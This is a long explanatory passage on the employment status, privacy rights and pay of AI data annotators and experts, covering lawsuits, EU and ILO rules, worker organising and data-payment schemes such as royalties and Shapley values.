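Misclassification means treating someone as an independent contractor when the law would count them as an employee. California's "ABC test" makes this risky for companies. As King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains, a worker there is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
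- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business.
- **C:** the worker has an independent business of the same kind.

Suppose a vendor hires a television writer to produce dialogue for a lab, and records his screen while he works. If he has other clients, the vendor may be able to prove C. But the recording suggests control, which weakens the vendor's case on A, and the vendor will struggle to prove B because he makes the training data it sells. If the vendor can't prove B, he would be an employee even if it proved A and C.

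California exempts several licensed professions, including law and accountancy, from this test and applies an older one that weighs many factors together. The exemption covers people who are practising their profession, so a court might have to decide whether a lawyer who writes rubrics about supply contracts is practising law.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, initially puts less of the burden of proof on the company. A worker must first show facts indicating that the platform controls her work, as judged by her own country's law. The court then presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

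Parts of the directive also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell them how automated systems judge their work, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. These rules would help someone who logs in and finds no tasks.

### Where the EU directive applies

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, that hadn't published a draft.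 Unions also fear that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in writing a directive into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over the directive on whistleblowers. But a fine doesn't help workers, who generally can't use a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. An annotator in Tallinn can now rely on the presumption of employment, while one doing the same tasks in Berlin has to rely on ordinary German law.

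The directive's definition is broad enough to include much annotation work, though the directive doesn't single out annotation. It covers paid work that a platform organises at a customer's request, whether online or in a particular place, if the platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. A platform like Scale's Outlier, which hands out tasks online and tracks the people who do them, very probably qualifies.

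However, the directive covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't protect someone in Kenya who labels images for a French company. Someone in Paris who sells recordings of her own phone calls through an app may also fall outside it, because it isn't obvious that she is doing work that the app organises.

Subcontracting is another weak point. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, call it the structural problem of German food delivery, and the chamber that represents Germany's states has suggested making platforms employ their couriers directly. The directive requires governments to give people hired through an intermediary the same protection as those hired directly, but each government can decide how.

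### Suits against Scale, Surge and Mercor

McKinney v. Scale AI has advanced the furthest of the American cases. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, filed the suit in San Francisco in December 2024 against Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of contributors' computers, docked their pay when a task took longer than estimated, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims.

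The parties settled before trial for $12.5 million, and the court has given preliminary approval. The fund covers people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Scale denied liability, and no court decided whether its contributors were employees. King & Siegel, which represents employees in such cases, thinks the settlement suggests that companies like Scale would find the ABC test hard to pass, and the firm may be right.

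The settlement is small for Scale, at roughly 0.9% to 1.4% of its 2024 revenue, depending on which revenue estimate is correct. If 10,000 people claimed and a third of the money went on legal fees, each would get about $833.

King & Siegel's account also mentions no promise to treat contributors as employees in future. San Francisco got such a promise from a different kind of company, a staffing app for delivery drivers. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reports that the app agreed to reclassify all its California workers as employees. The city brought that case, and a public authority may care more about future conditions than former workers seeking back pay do.

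American data workers can't count on the federal government to do the same. In May 2025 the Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale that had begun under President Biden. Gazetteer SF reports that on the same day a former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale and HireArt over alleged wage theft. She says she did similar work as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and finally on a salary. If she can prove that, Scale will have a harder time justifying the changes in her employment status.

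Contributors to Outlier have also sued over health and safety, saying they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Lawsuits over the status of AI trainers were still pending in California in July 2026, according to Kaufman Dolowich's *The Recorder, “‘Hidden Workforce’* (2026).

Surge faces similar allegations. In May 2025 a contributor to its platform Data Annotation filed a proposed class action in San Francisco, claiming that Surge had misclassified people to avoid paying wages and benefits it owed them, including pay for training. Surge said the case had no merit.

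The suit against Mercor could be the largest by number of people. White v. Mercor, filed in a federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026, alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). It is separate from the class actions over Mercor's data breach. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

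In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, and companies' contracts often require each worker to bring a claim alone. If each of the 30,000 were owed $2,000, a joint claim would be worth $60 million and attract good lawyers, but a lawyer might not take a single claim for $2,000. Mercor could therefore avoid most of the cost without showing that its contributors are contractors.

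### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan courts have gone further on whether workers can sue a client as well as the firm that hired them. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. He alleged forced labour, unsafe conditions and union-busting, and said Sama had dismissed him for organising his colleagues. Sama denied wrongdoing. Meta argued that it wasn't his employer and that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it was a foreign company.

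A second case began in 2023, after Sama stopped moderating content for Meta, and grew to include 185 moderators. They allege that Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel, which took over the work, refused to hire former Sama workers. In June 2023 a judge provisionally ruled that Meta was their primary employer.

Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's objections in September 2024 and let both cases proceed. The ruling allowed moderators to sue a foreign client in the country where they worked. The court did not decide whether Meta or Sama had harmed them.

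The moderators have substantial evidence of harm. In December 2024 they filed medical reports from a Kenyan doctor who had diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD. A doctor's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but he examined people who were already suing, and the companies can contest his findings.

### Taking back consent

European law gives contributors more control over their data than over their pay. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers record Outlier contributors' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds while they work. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over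 Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Contributors also have to send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators haven't found any wrongdoing. Their decision may depend partly on whether the contributors' agreement counts as consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR requires consent to be free, and a person who would lose her income by refusing may not be free to refuse.

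Consent also has to be as easy to withdraw as to give. Suppose a woman in Vienna sells a recording of a phone call, and the buyer relies on her consent. She can withdraw that consent at any time, even if the licence is labelled "irrevocable". The buyer must then stop using her personal data. It must also delete the recording unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. It must tell the companies it passed the recording to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

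Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, so a model trained last year on someone's recording doesn't become illegal when she changes her mind. In December 2024 the EU's data-protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that a regulator can order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. This is a serious threat to a lab that never had permission, but it offers much less to someone who agreed and later regretted it.

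A company can also use a contributor's data without relying on her consent, by claiming that it needs the data to carry out a contract with her or that it has a "legitimate interest" in using it. She then has no consent to withdraw. She can object to a use based on legitimate interest, but the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons. To know her rights, she therefore needs to find out which legal ground the company relies on.

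### What labs have to disclose

California and the EU now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but readers learn very little from these summaries about the people who made the data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to describe their datasets in general terms. They have to say where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed any of it, whether it includes personal information and when they collected it, but not how many people produced it or what those people earned.

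The EU's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers user data, and it includes post-training as well as earlier stages. But a general description is enough for most private datasets, so a lab could comply without naming its vendors or the countries where they recruit.

A reader of such a summary might learn that a lab had bought some video labels, but not about anything like the Musen pay cut. Most of what is known about pay has come from job advertisements, leaks, surveys and people willing to risk breaking their confidentiality agreements.

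### The first international convention on platform work

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted a binding treaty on platform work, Convention 193. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain and India abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*. The American delegate objected to binding rules for fast-changing parts of the economy.

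The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work and includes the self-employed, so it should reach many annotators and experts who fall outside ordinary employment law. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the convention addresses. The convention directs countries to judge a worker's status mainly by the facts, regardless of the label in her contract. If an automated system closes her account, she can ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". She can also leave a situation without punishment if she reasonably believes it puts her life or health in serious and imminent danger.

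De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, thinks this should protect online workers from having to keep looking at harmful content. A vendor could reply that distress that builds up over months isn't an imminent danger. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the talks, tends to read the treaty generously, though he is open about his role and the treaty's compromises.

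Some of those compromises matter a great deal for data work. The treaty guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and countries need only "give consideration" to extending it to everyone else. The terms of the work should "preferably" follow the law of the place where the worker does it, unless national law or another agreement provides otherwise. Because this rule isn't firm, a contract could require a contributor in Cairo to go to court in California to claim $60 for unpaid work.

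The treaty might not cover an outsourcing office like Sama's at all. Its definition of a platform requires automated decision-making, so a firm whose human managers assign all the tasks could argue that it isn't a platform.

The treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. It enters into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before the middle of 2027. Americans are unlikely to benefit soon, because their government voted against it.

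### What organising has won

American law protects employees who bargain collectively, but contributors who work as independent contractors may be breaking competition law if they agree on a minimum price. The 1,000 lawyers in the earlier example, who would all gain by holding out for $20,000, could face a price-fixing case. The EU has been more lenient since 2022, when the Commission said it would allow self-employed people who work alone to bargain together in many situations.

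The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises Google's employees and its contractors' staff, has won a raise without a formal contract. In January 2023, after a public campaign, pay for people who rated search results for a subsidiary of the vendor Appen rose from about $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50. For someone with 29 paid hours a week, an extra $4 an hour would add about $6,000 a year. But Google ended its contract with Appen a year later.

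Workers who handled content for YouTube Music at another contractor, Cognizant, voted 41 to 0 to join the union in April 2023. American labour officials ruled that Google was the workers' joint employer and had to bargain with them. Google refused and went to court, and its contract with Cognizant ended before the workers had an agreement.

In Kenya, more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled material for Meta, TikTok and OpenAI voted in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. The clearest gain for its members is the court ruling that lets them sue Meta.

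Kenya's Data Labelers Association began in early 2025 and represents annotators, many of whom work through online platforms. It campaigns for written contracts, fair pay and mental-health support. So far it has given these workers a public voice they previously lacked, but it has not won the right to bargain with Scale or Appen.

Performers have done best, because many already had a strong union and employers who needed them. In July 2025, members of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA approved a video-game contract after a strike of almost eleven months. Companies that sign it must explain the intended use and get a performer's consent before they make a digital copy of the performer's voice or likeness. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike.

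The contract protects only the people who work under it, so it doesn't help a voice actor without union protection or someone who sells her voice to an app.

### Can vendors move the work?

A vendor can respond to a new law or a union by hiring somewhere else. In 2024 Scale's platform Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya, and contributors lost their accounts with little warning. Meta moved moderation work from Kenya to Ghana after the lawsuits. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that moderators in Accra were preparing their own lawsuits over similar harm.

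A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024 would have protected foreign clients from the kind of lawsuit that Meta faced. Its supporters wanted to attract outsourcing jobs, and their fear of losing those jobs was reasonable, although the bill would have left moderators able to sue only the local contractor.

Expert work is harder to move, but companies can still move some of it. A lab that needs expertise in California law will probably have to hire a lawyer licensed there. If it only wants general advice about contracts, its vendor can recruit in Texas instead and avoid the ABC test. People can label images almost anywhere with an internet connection, so national rules protect the lowest-paid workers least.

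The best reply to this problem is that governments could regulate the labs wherever they sell their models. Contributors may live in a hundred countries, but a few companies buy most of their work. Mercor, for instance, gets most of its revenue from labs. Suppose a Kenyan rule adds $2 to the cost of an hour's annotation, and a lab buys 30,000 hours a month. The lab could save $60,000 a month by moving the work to another country, minus the cost of recruiting and training new people. If an EU rule instead applied the same standard to all the data behind any model sold in Europe, the lab could not avoid the added cost by moving the work.

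Such a rule would be hard to enforce while labs can keep their vendors secret. Regulators would need to know which companies supplied the data and where the contributors worked, even if the public didn't. The EU's 2024 corporate due diligence law requires some very large companies to check for abuses among their suppliers, but the EU has since narrowed the law and postponed its start.

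## Could contributors be paid more fairly, and at what price?

A pay rule covering all the data behind a model would make that data more expensive, though probably by less than labs fear. Labs could also require their vendors to pay minimum rates, and contributors could claim a share of later sales or license their data as a group. Governments and charities could pay for datasets, and communities could collect their own.

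| Scheme | Who pays | Who gains | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | Labs, vendors or both | Contributors who keep their work | Voluntary guidance for labs |
| Royalties | Later buyers, or the vendor from its share | Contributors whose data sells again | Resale payments by a non-profit in India |
| Cooperative or collective licence | Labs that need the whole group's data | Members, depending on how they divide the money | Licences written for minority-language data |
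| Public funding | Taxpayers and donors | Contributors, and anyone who uses the data, including labs | Free speech datasets in Indian languages |
| Community-run collection | Mostly research and charity budgets | Contributors and the people the data describes | Small datasets on abuse and violence |

### What a raise would cost

Suppose contributors receive two thirds of what a lab pays, as they do at Mercor, and their pay rises by 20%. On a $100 order, their $67 becomes about $80. The price to the lab depends on what the vendor does next:

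| The vendor's response | Lab pays | Contributors get | Vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the exact cost | $113 | $80 | $33 |
| Absorbs the cost | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Insists on keeping a third of the price | $120 | $80 | $40 |

A vendor could also cancel out the 20% raise by cutting the time it allows for a task from six hours to five, so a pay floor has to cover all the hours people work.

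The lab might respond by buying less. If its budget were fixed, it would order about 12% less at the 13% higher price. Contributors as a group would still earn 6% more, but some would lose work. If the lab cut its order by more than 17%, the group would earn less than before.

Labs that train models on expert tasks have little reason to cut orders so sharply. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task. If the task costs $1,000, a 13% price rise adds only 4% to the combined bill. Raising contributors' pay also adds little to the price when they receive a small share of it. Sama's employees took home at most about 17% of what OpenAI paid, so doubling their pay would have raised the price by at most about 17%.

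A minimum rate can even create jobs when a vendor has power over pay. In the earlier example, the vendor wouldn't hire an eleventh rater at $21 an hour because it would have to raise the other ten's pay too. If the law sets a minimum of $21, the vendor has to give the ten that raise anyway. Hiring the eleventh then adds only $21 an hour to its costs, and her work brings in $28, so the vendor hires her. A minimum above $28 would reduce the number of jobs instead.

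### Voluntary standards

A single vendor would struggle to set a decent pay floor by itself. The founder of a data firm told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that newcomers quote very low rates to win projects, so firms that budget for fair pay lose those projects. Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, found in 2025 that only 4 of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage.

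The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, therefore wrote its sourcing guidance for the buyers. It advises them to pay at least a local living wage, give clear instructions, offer workers a way to raise problems and try out each task on a few people before launch. Such a trial would help workers like the Telus rater who was paid for five minutes to check a ten-minute video. Google DeepMind worked with the Partnership to apply the guidance, and they published an account in 2022. But no lab has to follow it, and Fairwork's result suggests that many buyers don't insist on even the minimum wage. The living-wage standard also doesn't help buyers decide what a lawyer's or a nurse's knowledge is worth.

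### Paying again when data sells again

At a garment factory in Karur, in southern India, 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras while they work. One irons clothes with a camera on his forehead for six to eight hours a day, which adds about 10,000 rupees ($110) a month to his wages, according to Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*. The buyer can keep selling the video for years, perhaps to companies building robots to iron clothes. A royalty would give the worker a share of each sale.

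Royalties could substantially raise experts' pay. In the earlier resale example, the lawyer got none of the extra $50 that the vendor made by selling her dataset to six buyers. A royalty of two thirds of that would have raised her pay from $67 to $100.

Few known deals work this way. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 publicly reported sales of news, images, academic writing, users' posts and other material. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those had a publicly reported value, $2,500. The deals without revenue sharing whose values were disclosed were worth $677.3 million in total. The other five revenue-sharing deals may be worth much more than $2,500, so the comparison partly reflects which values were disclosed.

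Royalties also arrive late, if at all. A contributor who accepts $40 and a share of future sales instead of $67 takes a risk that the vendor could bear more easily. Royalties are safer for contributors as an addition to pay than as a substitute for it.

When a vendor resells one dataset, it can split the royalty among contributors in proportion to the hours each person worked. Sharing a lab's revenue from a finished model is much harder, because someone has to work out how much each dataset contributed.

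### The Shapley value

Economists often answer that question with the Shapley value, which is a person's average added value over all the orders in which contributors could join. Suppose two datasets are worth 10 each alone but only 12 together, because they overlap:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 2 |
| B, then A | 2 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 6 | 6 |

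For *n* contributors, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

Here V is the value of a group's data, and the sum covers every group S that could join before person *i*. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before person *i*.

The two Shapley values add up to 12, the full value of the data. But if either owner withdraws, the lab loses only 2. A lab that negotiates with each owner separately can point this out to both and pay a total of 4 for data worth 12. If the owners negotiate together, they can threaten to withdraw data worth 12. The Shapley value is therefore a rule for dividing money that a lab has agreed to pay, and it doesn't give contributors the power to obtain it.

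Some economists would rather pay people according to what the buyer would lose without them. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, modelled a buyer with a fixed budget and contributors who decide whether to take part. This rule always has a stable outcome, in which nobody would gain by joining or leaving, whereas Shapley payments may not have one. If each person's costs are small compared with the budget, the buyer gets at least about half of the best value the budget could buy. But under this rule, the buyer in the two-dataset example, with a budget of 12, would pay each owner 2 and keep the other 8, which few contributors would consider fair.

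Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The exact calculation requires training and scoring a separate model for every combination of datasets, and 20 datasets have more than a million combinations. For post-training data, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains only one model per dataset and uses those to estimate the models for the other combinations. The method still has to score every combination, and its estimates may not match models trained on the combined data.

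Another shortcut is to sample. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders and trains stand-in models that need less compute. This takes at most 1,280 training runs for 20 datasets, but could take 1.9 million for Mercor's 30,000 contractors. A lab would therefore have to value contractors' work in batches and split the payment for each batch by hours worked. A lawyer who contributed rare knowledge would then earn the same hourly rate as everyone else in the batch. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, conclude that many valuation methods are still impractical for large models. They doubt that the methods needing the least compute, which look for similarities between training text and a model's answers, are accurate enough to set pay.

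Paying for data is easier at the moment of use. Parallel, a start-up run by the former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, launched a service called Index in May 2026. An AI agent may consult hundreds of sources for one task, and Parallel estimates each source's Shapley value for that task. It plans to pay publishers based on these estimates, according to Fortune (2026), itself a member of Index. This could work for a newspaper whose articles an agent looks up, but it doesn't help a lawyer whose rubric has already changed a model's parameters.

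### Copies and invented identities

A payment formula also gives people a reason to cheat. Suppose the owner of dataset A submits a second copy under another name. The copy adds nothing to the model, but the formula now counts three contributors. B's owner adds 10 if she joins first, which now happens in a third of the orders, and 2 otherwise. Her Shapley value falls from 6 to 4.67, and A's owner collects 7.33 for the two copies. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that when datasets overlap like this, a second copy never reduces the cheater's total pay.

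Paying for each item according to what the lab would lose without it reverses the incentive to submit copies. If A's owner submits two copies of A, the lab loses nothing by dropping either one, so both earn nothing. But two honest lawyers who wrote the same thing would also earn nothing.

People can also gain by splitting their data between several names, without copying any of it. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) describe two datasets that are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each owner gets 1/2. If one owner divides her data between two names and all three parts are necessary, each name gets 1/3 and she collects 2/3. They use this case to prove that no system can pay exact Shapley values to every name submitted and also remove the incentive to invent names.

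As a partial remedy, they group similar items and pay each group as if it were one contributor. In their tests on artificial data, cheats who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates earned 1.74 times the honest amount without grouping and 0.96 times with it. Grouping can't detect someone who splits her data into parts that look nothing alike. To catch her, a vendor needs other evidence, such as identity checks, which means storing the kind of documents that hackers allegedly took from Mercor.

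### Is data a form of labour?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) proposed the broader change of treating the data people produce online at least partly as labour. Technology companies had come to treat this data as free. The paper argues that this gives people less incentive to supply data, divides the gains unequally and feeds fears of automation. The researchers expected the dominant companies to resist the change, because they benefit from free data, but suggested that competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" could overcome that resistance. Two of the researchers, Lanier and Weyl, hoped that data work could provide income and a sense of purpose if traditional occupations disappeared.

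A common objection is that each person would receive almost nothing, and for everyday online records this is largely right. Jia and colleagues report that Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid none of it to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit had roughly 73 million daily users at the time, so an equal split would have given each less than $3.

Kandpal and Raffel reach a similar result by estimating what it would cost to have people write the training text of 64 models from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour. At that rate, a blog post is worth $4 and a novel $150, yet the datasets would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. A lab could therefore face a very large bill while most writers received very little. The wage and typing speed are deliberately low, but the estimate measures the cost of replacing the text, not how much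 it improves a model. Kandpal and Raffel also acknowledge that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

The objection fails for expert data because far fewer people share the money. Mercor pays an average of $133 per contractor per day, and the royalty on six sales would add $33 to the lawyer's $67. Experts already earn wages for their data, so the labour movement is the part of the proposal that would make the most difference to them.

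Even ordinary speech can be worth paying for if it is scarce. An English speaker's small talk adds little to what labs already have, but there is much less material online in Kannada, a language with around 60 million speakers. TIME reported that a woman who read Kannada sentences aloud in 2023 earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage.

### Selling together

Songwriters have long collected small payments through collecting societies, which license many songs at once and divide the fees by how often each is played. A data cooperative could similarly hold its members' data and refuse to sell below an agreed price. It couldn't count how often a model uses each contribution, but it could divide the money by the hours each member contributed or spend it on something the members share.

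A cooperative's bargaining power would depend on whether the lab could get similar data elsewhere. A lab could get much of what a lawyers' cooperative knows from other lawyers, but few people outside a minority-language community can supply natural speech in its language. Some language communities have written their own licences for this reason. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mention the Kaitiakitanga Licence, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence and the Esethu Licence, all meant to stop companies from taking data without giving anything back.

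Contributors don't always want this control. Most contributors to Tattle's datasets on online abuse thought the people running the project should decide how to license the data. Some would let social media companies have the data for free if that protected even a few more women and queer people. One contributor disagreed and argued for more independence.

Tattle's pay was high for India but small in total. If all 23 contributors to its safety benchmark had attended all six workshops, their pay, including the final top-up, would have totalled about $4,200, or roughly $2 for each of the 2,000 prompts. That excludes the cost of staff, counselling and organising the sessions. The funder accepted the project only as a pilot, and Tattle expected funders to find the same approach too expensive for a larger dataset. Since contributors' pay per prompt was so low, the obstacle is more likely to be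 the cost of the care and discussion around the work, or the low prices of competing vendors, than the pay itself.

Gao and colleagues' workshops on news about violence against women were also small, with 79 people from 35 countries taking part between December 2024 and October 2025. Participants weren't paid for the first session. Those in later workshops received $60, or $100 if they led a group. The 28 people who went on to label articles on their own received $40 each, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five. Someone who labelled one article earned $40 for it, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or about $3 per article.

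The researchers chose this scale because they didn't want to reward only speed and volume. But their universities weren't set up to pay people in so many countries, so some payments came late and researchers had to advance money themselves. The 28 people labelled about 430 articles, counting an article once for each person who labelled it, whereas a lab may order 100,000 items at once.

### Karya and the problem of scale

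The Indian non-profit Karya comes closer to the scale labs need. It sells speech and text data at market rates, covers its costs, and passes the rest to low-income workers. It has also promised them all the revenue from resales, divided according to the hours they worked. By mid-2023 it had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 people, an average of about $29 each. Grants covered its 24 employees' salaries, so donors paid part of the cost of the data.

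Karya still paid about $5 (455 rupees) an hour in February 2026, according to NDTV. Policy Circle puts the top rate for Indian workers who film themselves at 450 rupees, so a commercial buyer can match Karya's pay when the data is scarce. Karya also still says its workers own their data and earn royalties whenever it is used. Policy Circle describes these royalties as thin and says commercial buyers prefer to buy data outright.

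Public funding can conflict with royalties. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that Karya helped to build between 2023 and 2025. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) says the data will be free for anyone to use. This benefits speakers of those dialects, whom technology companies have neglected. But nobody will pay royalties on data they can download free, and large labs can use it without paying any of the cost. Funders who want open data and fair pay therefore have to pay contributors properly at the start.

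The main limit on what Karya's workers earn has been the supply of tasks. In 2023 Karya capped each person's earnings at $1,500 so that others could have a turn, but none of its 30,000 workers had reached the cap. The villagers TIME met had each earned just under $50 for about six hours of work. By July 2026, Karya had signed up more than 200,000 people and paid them $4.42 million, an average of about $22 each. Karya says continuous access to work, rather than education, sets its top earners apart.

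Mercor pays out almost that $4.42 million in a day. The gap is smaller in hours. At $5 an hour, the money buys about 880,000 hours of work, which Mercor's contractors, who average $110 an hour, would complete in 24 days. None of the alternative schemes has yet worked at the scale the largest labs need, although Karya now counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its partners.

Karya aims to have paid $100 million in wages in India by 2030. Its figures imply that it paid about $1.2 million in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in the first half of 2025. To reach the target by the end of 2030, it would have to pay around $21 million a year, about nine times its recent rate. Labs or governments would have to order correspondingly more work.
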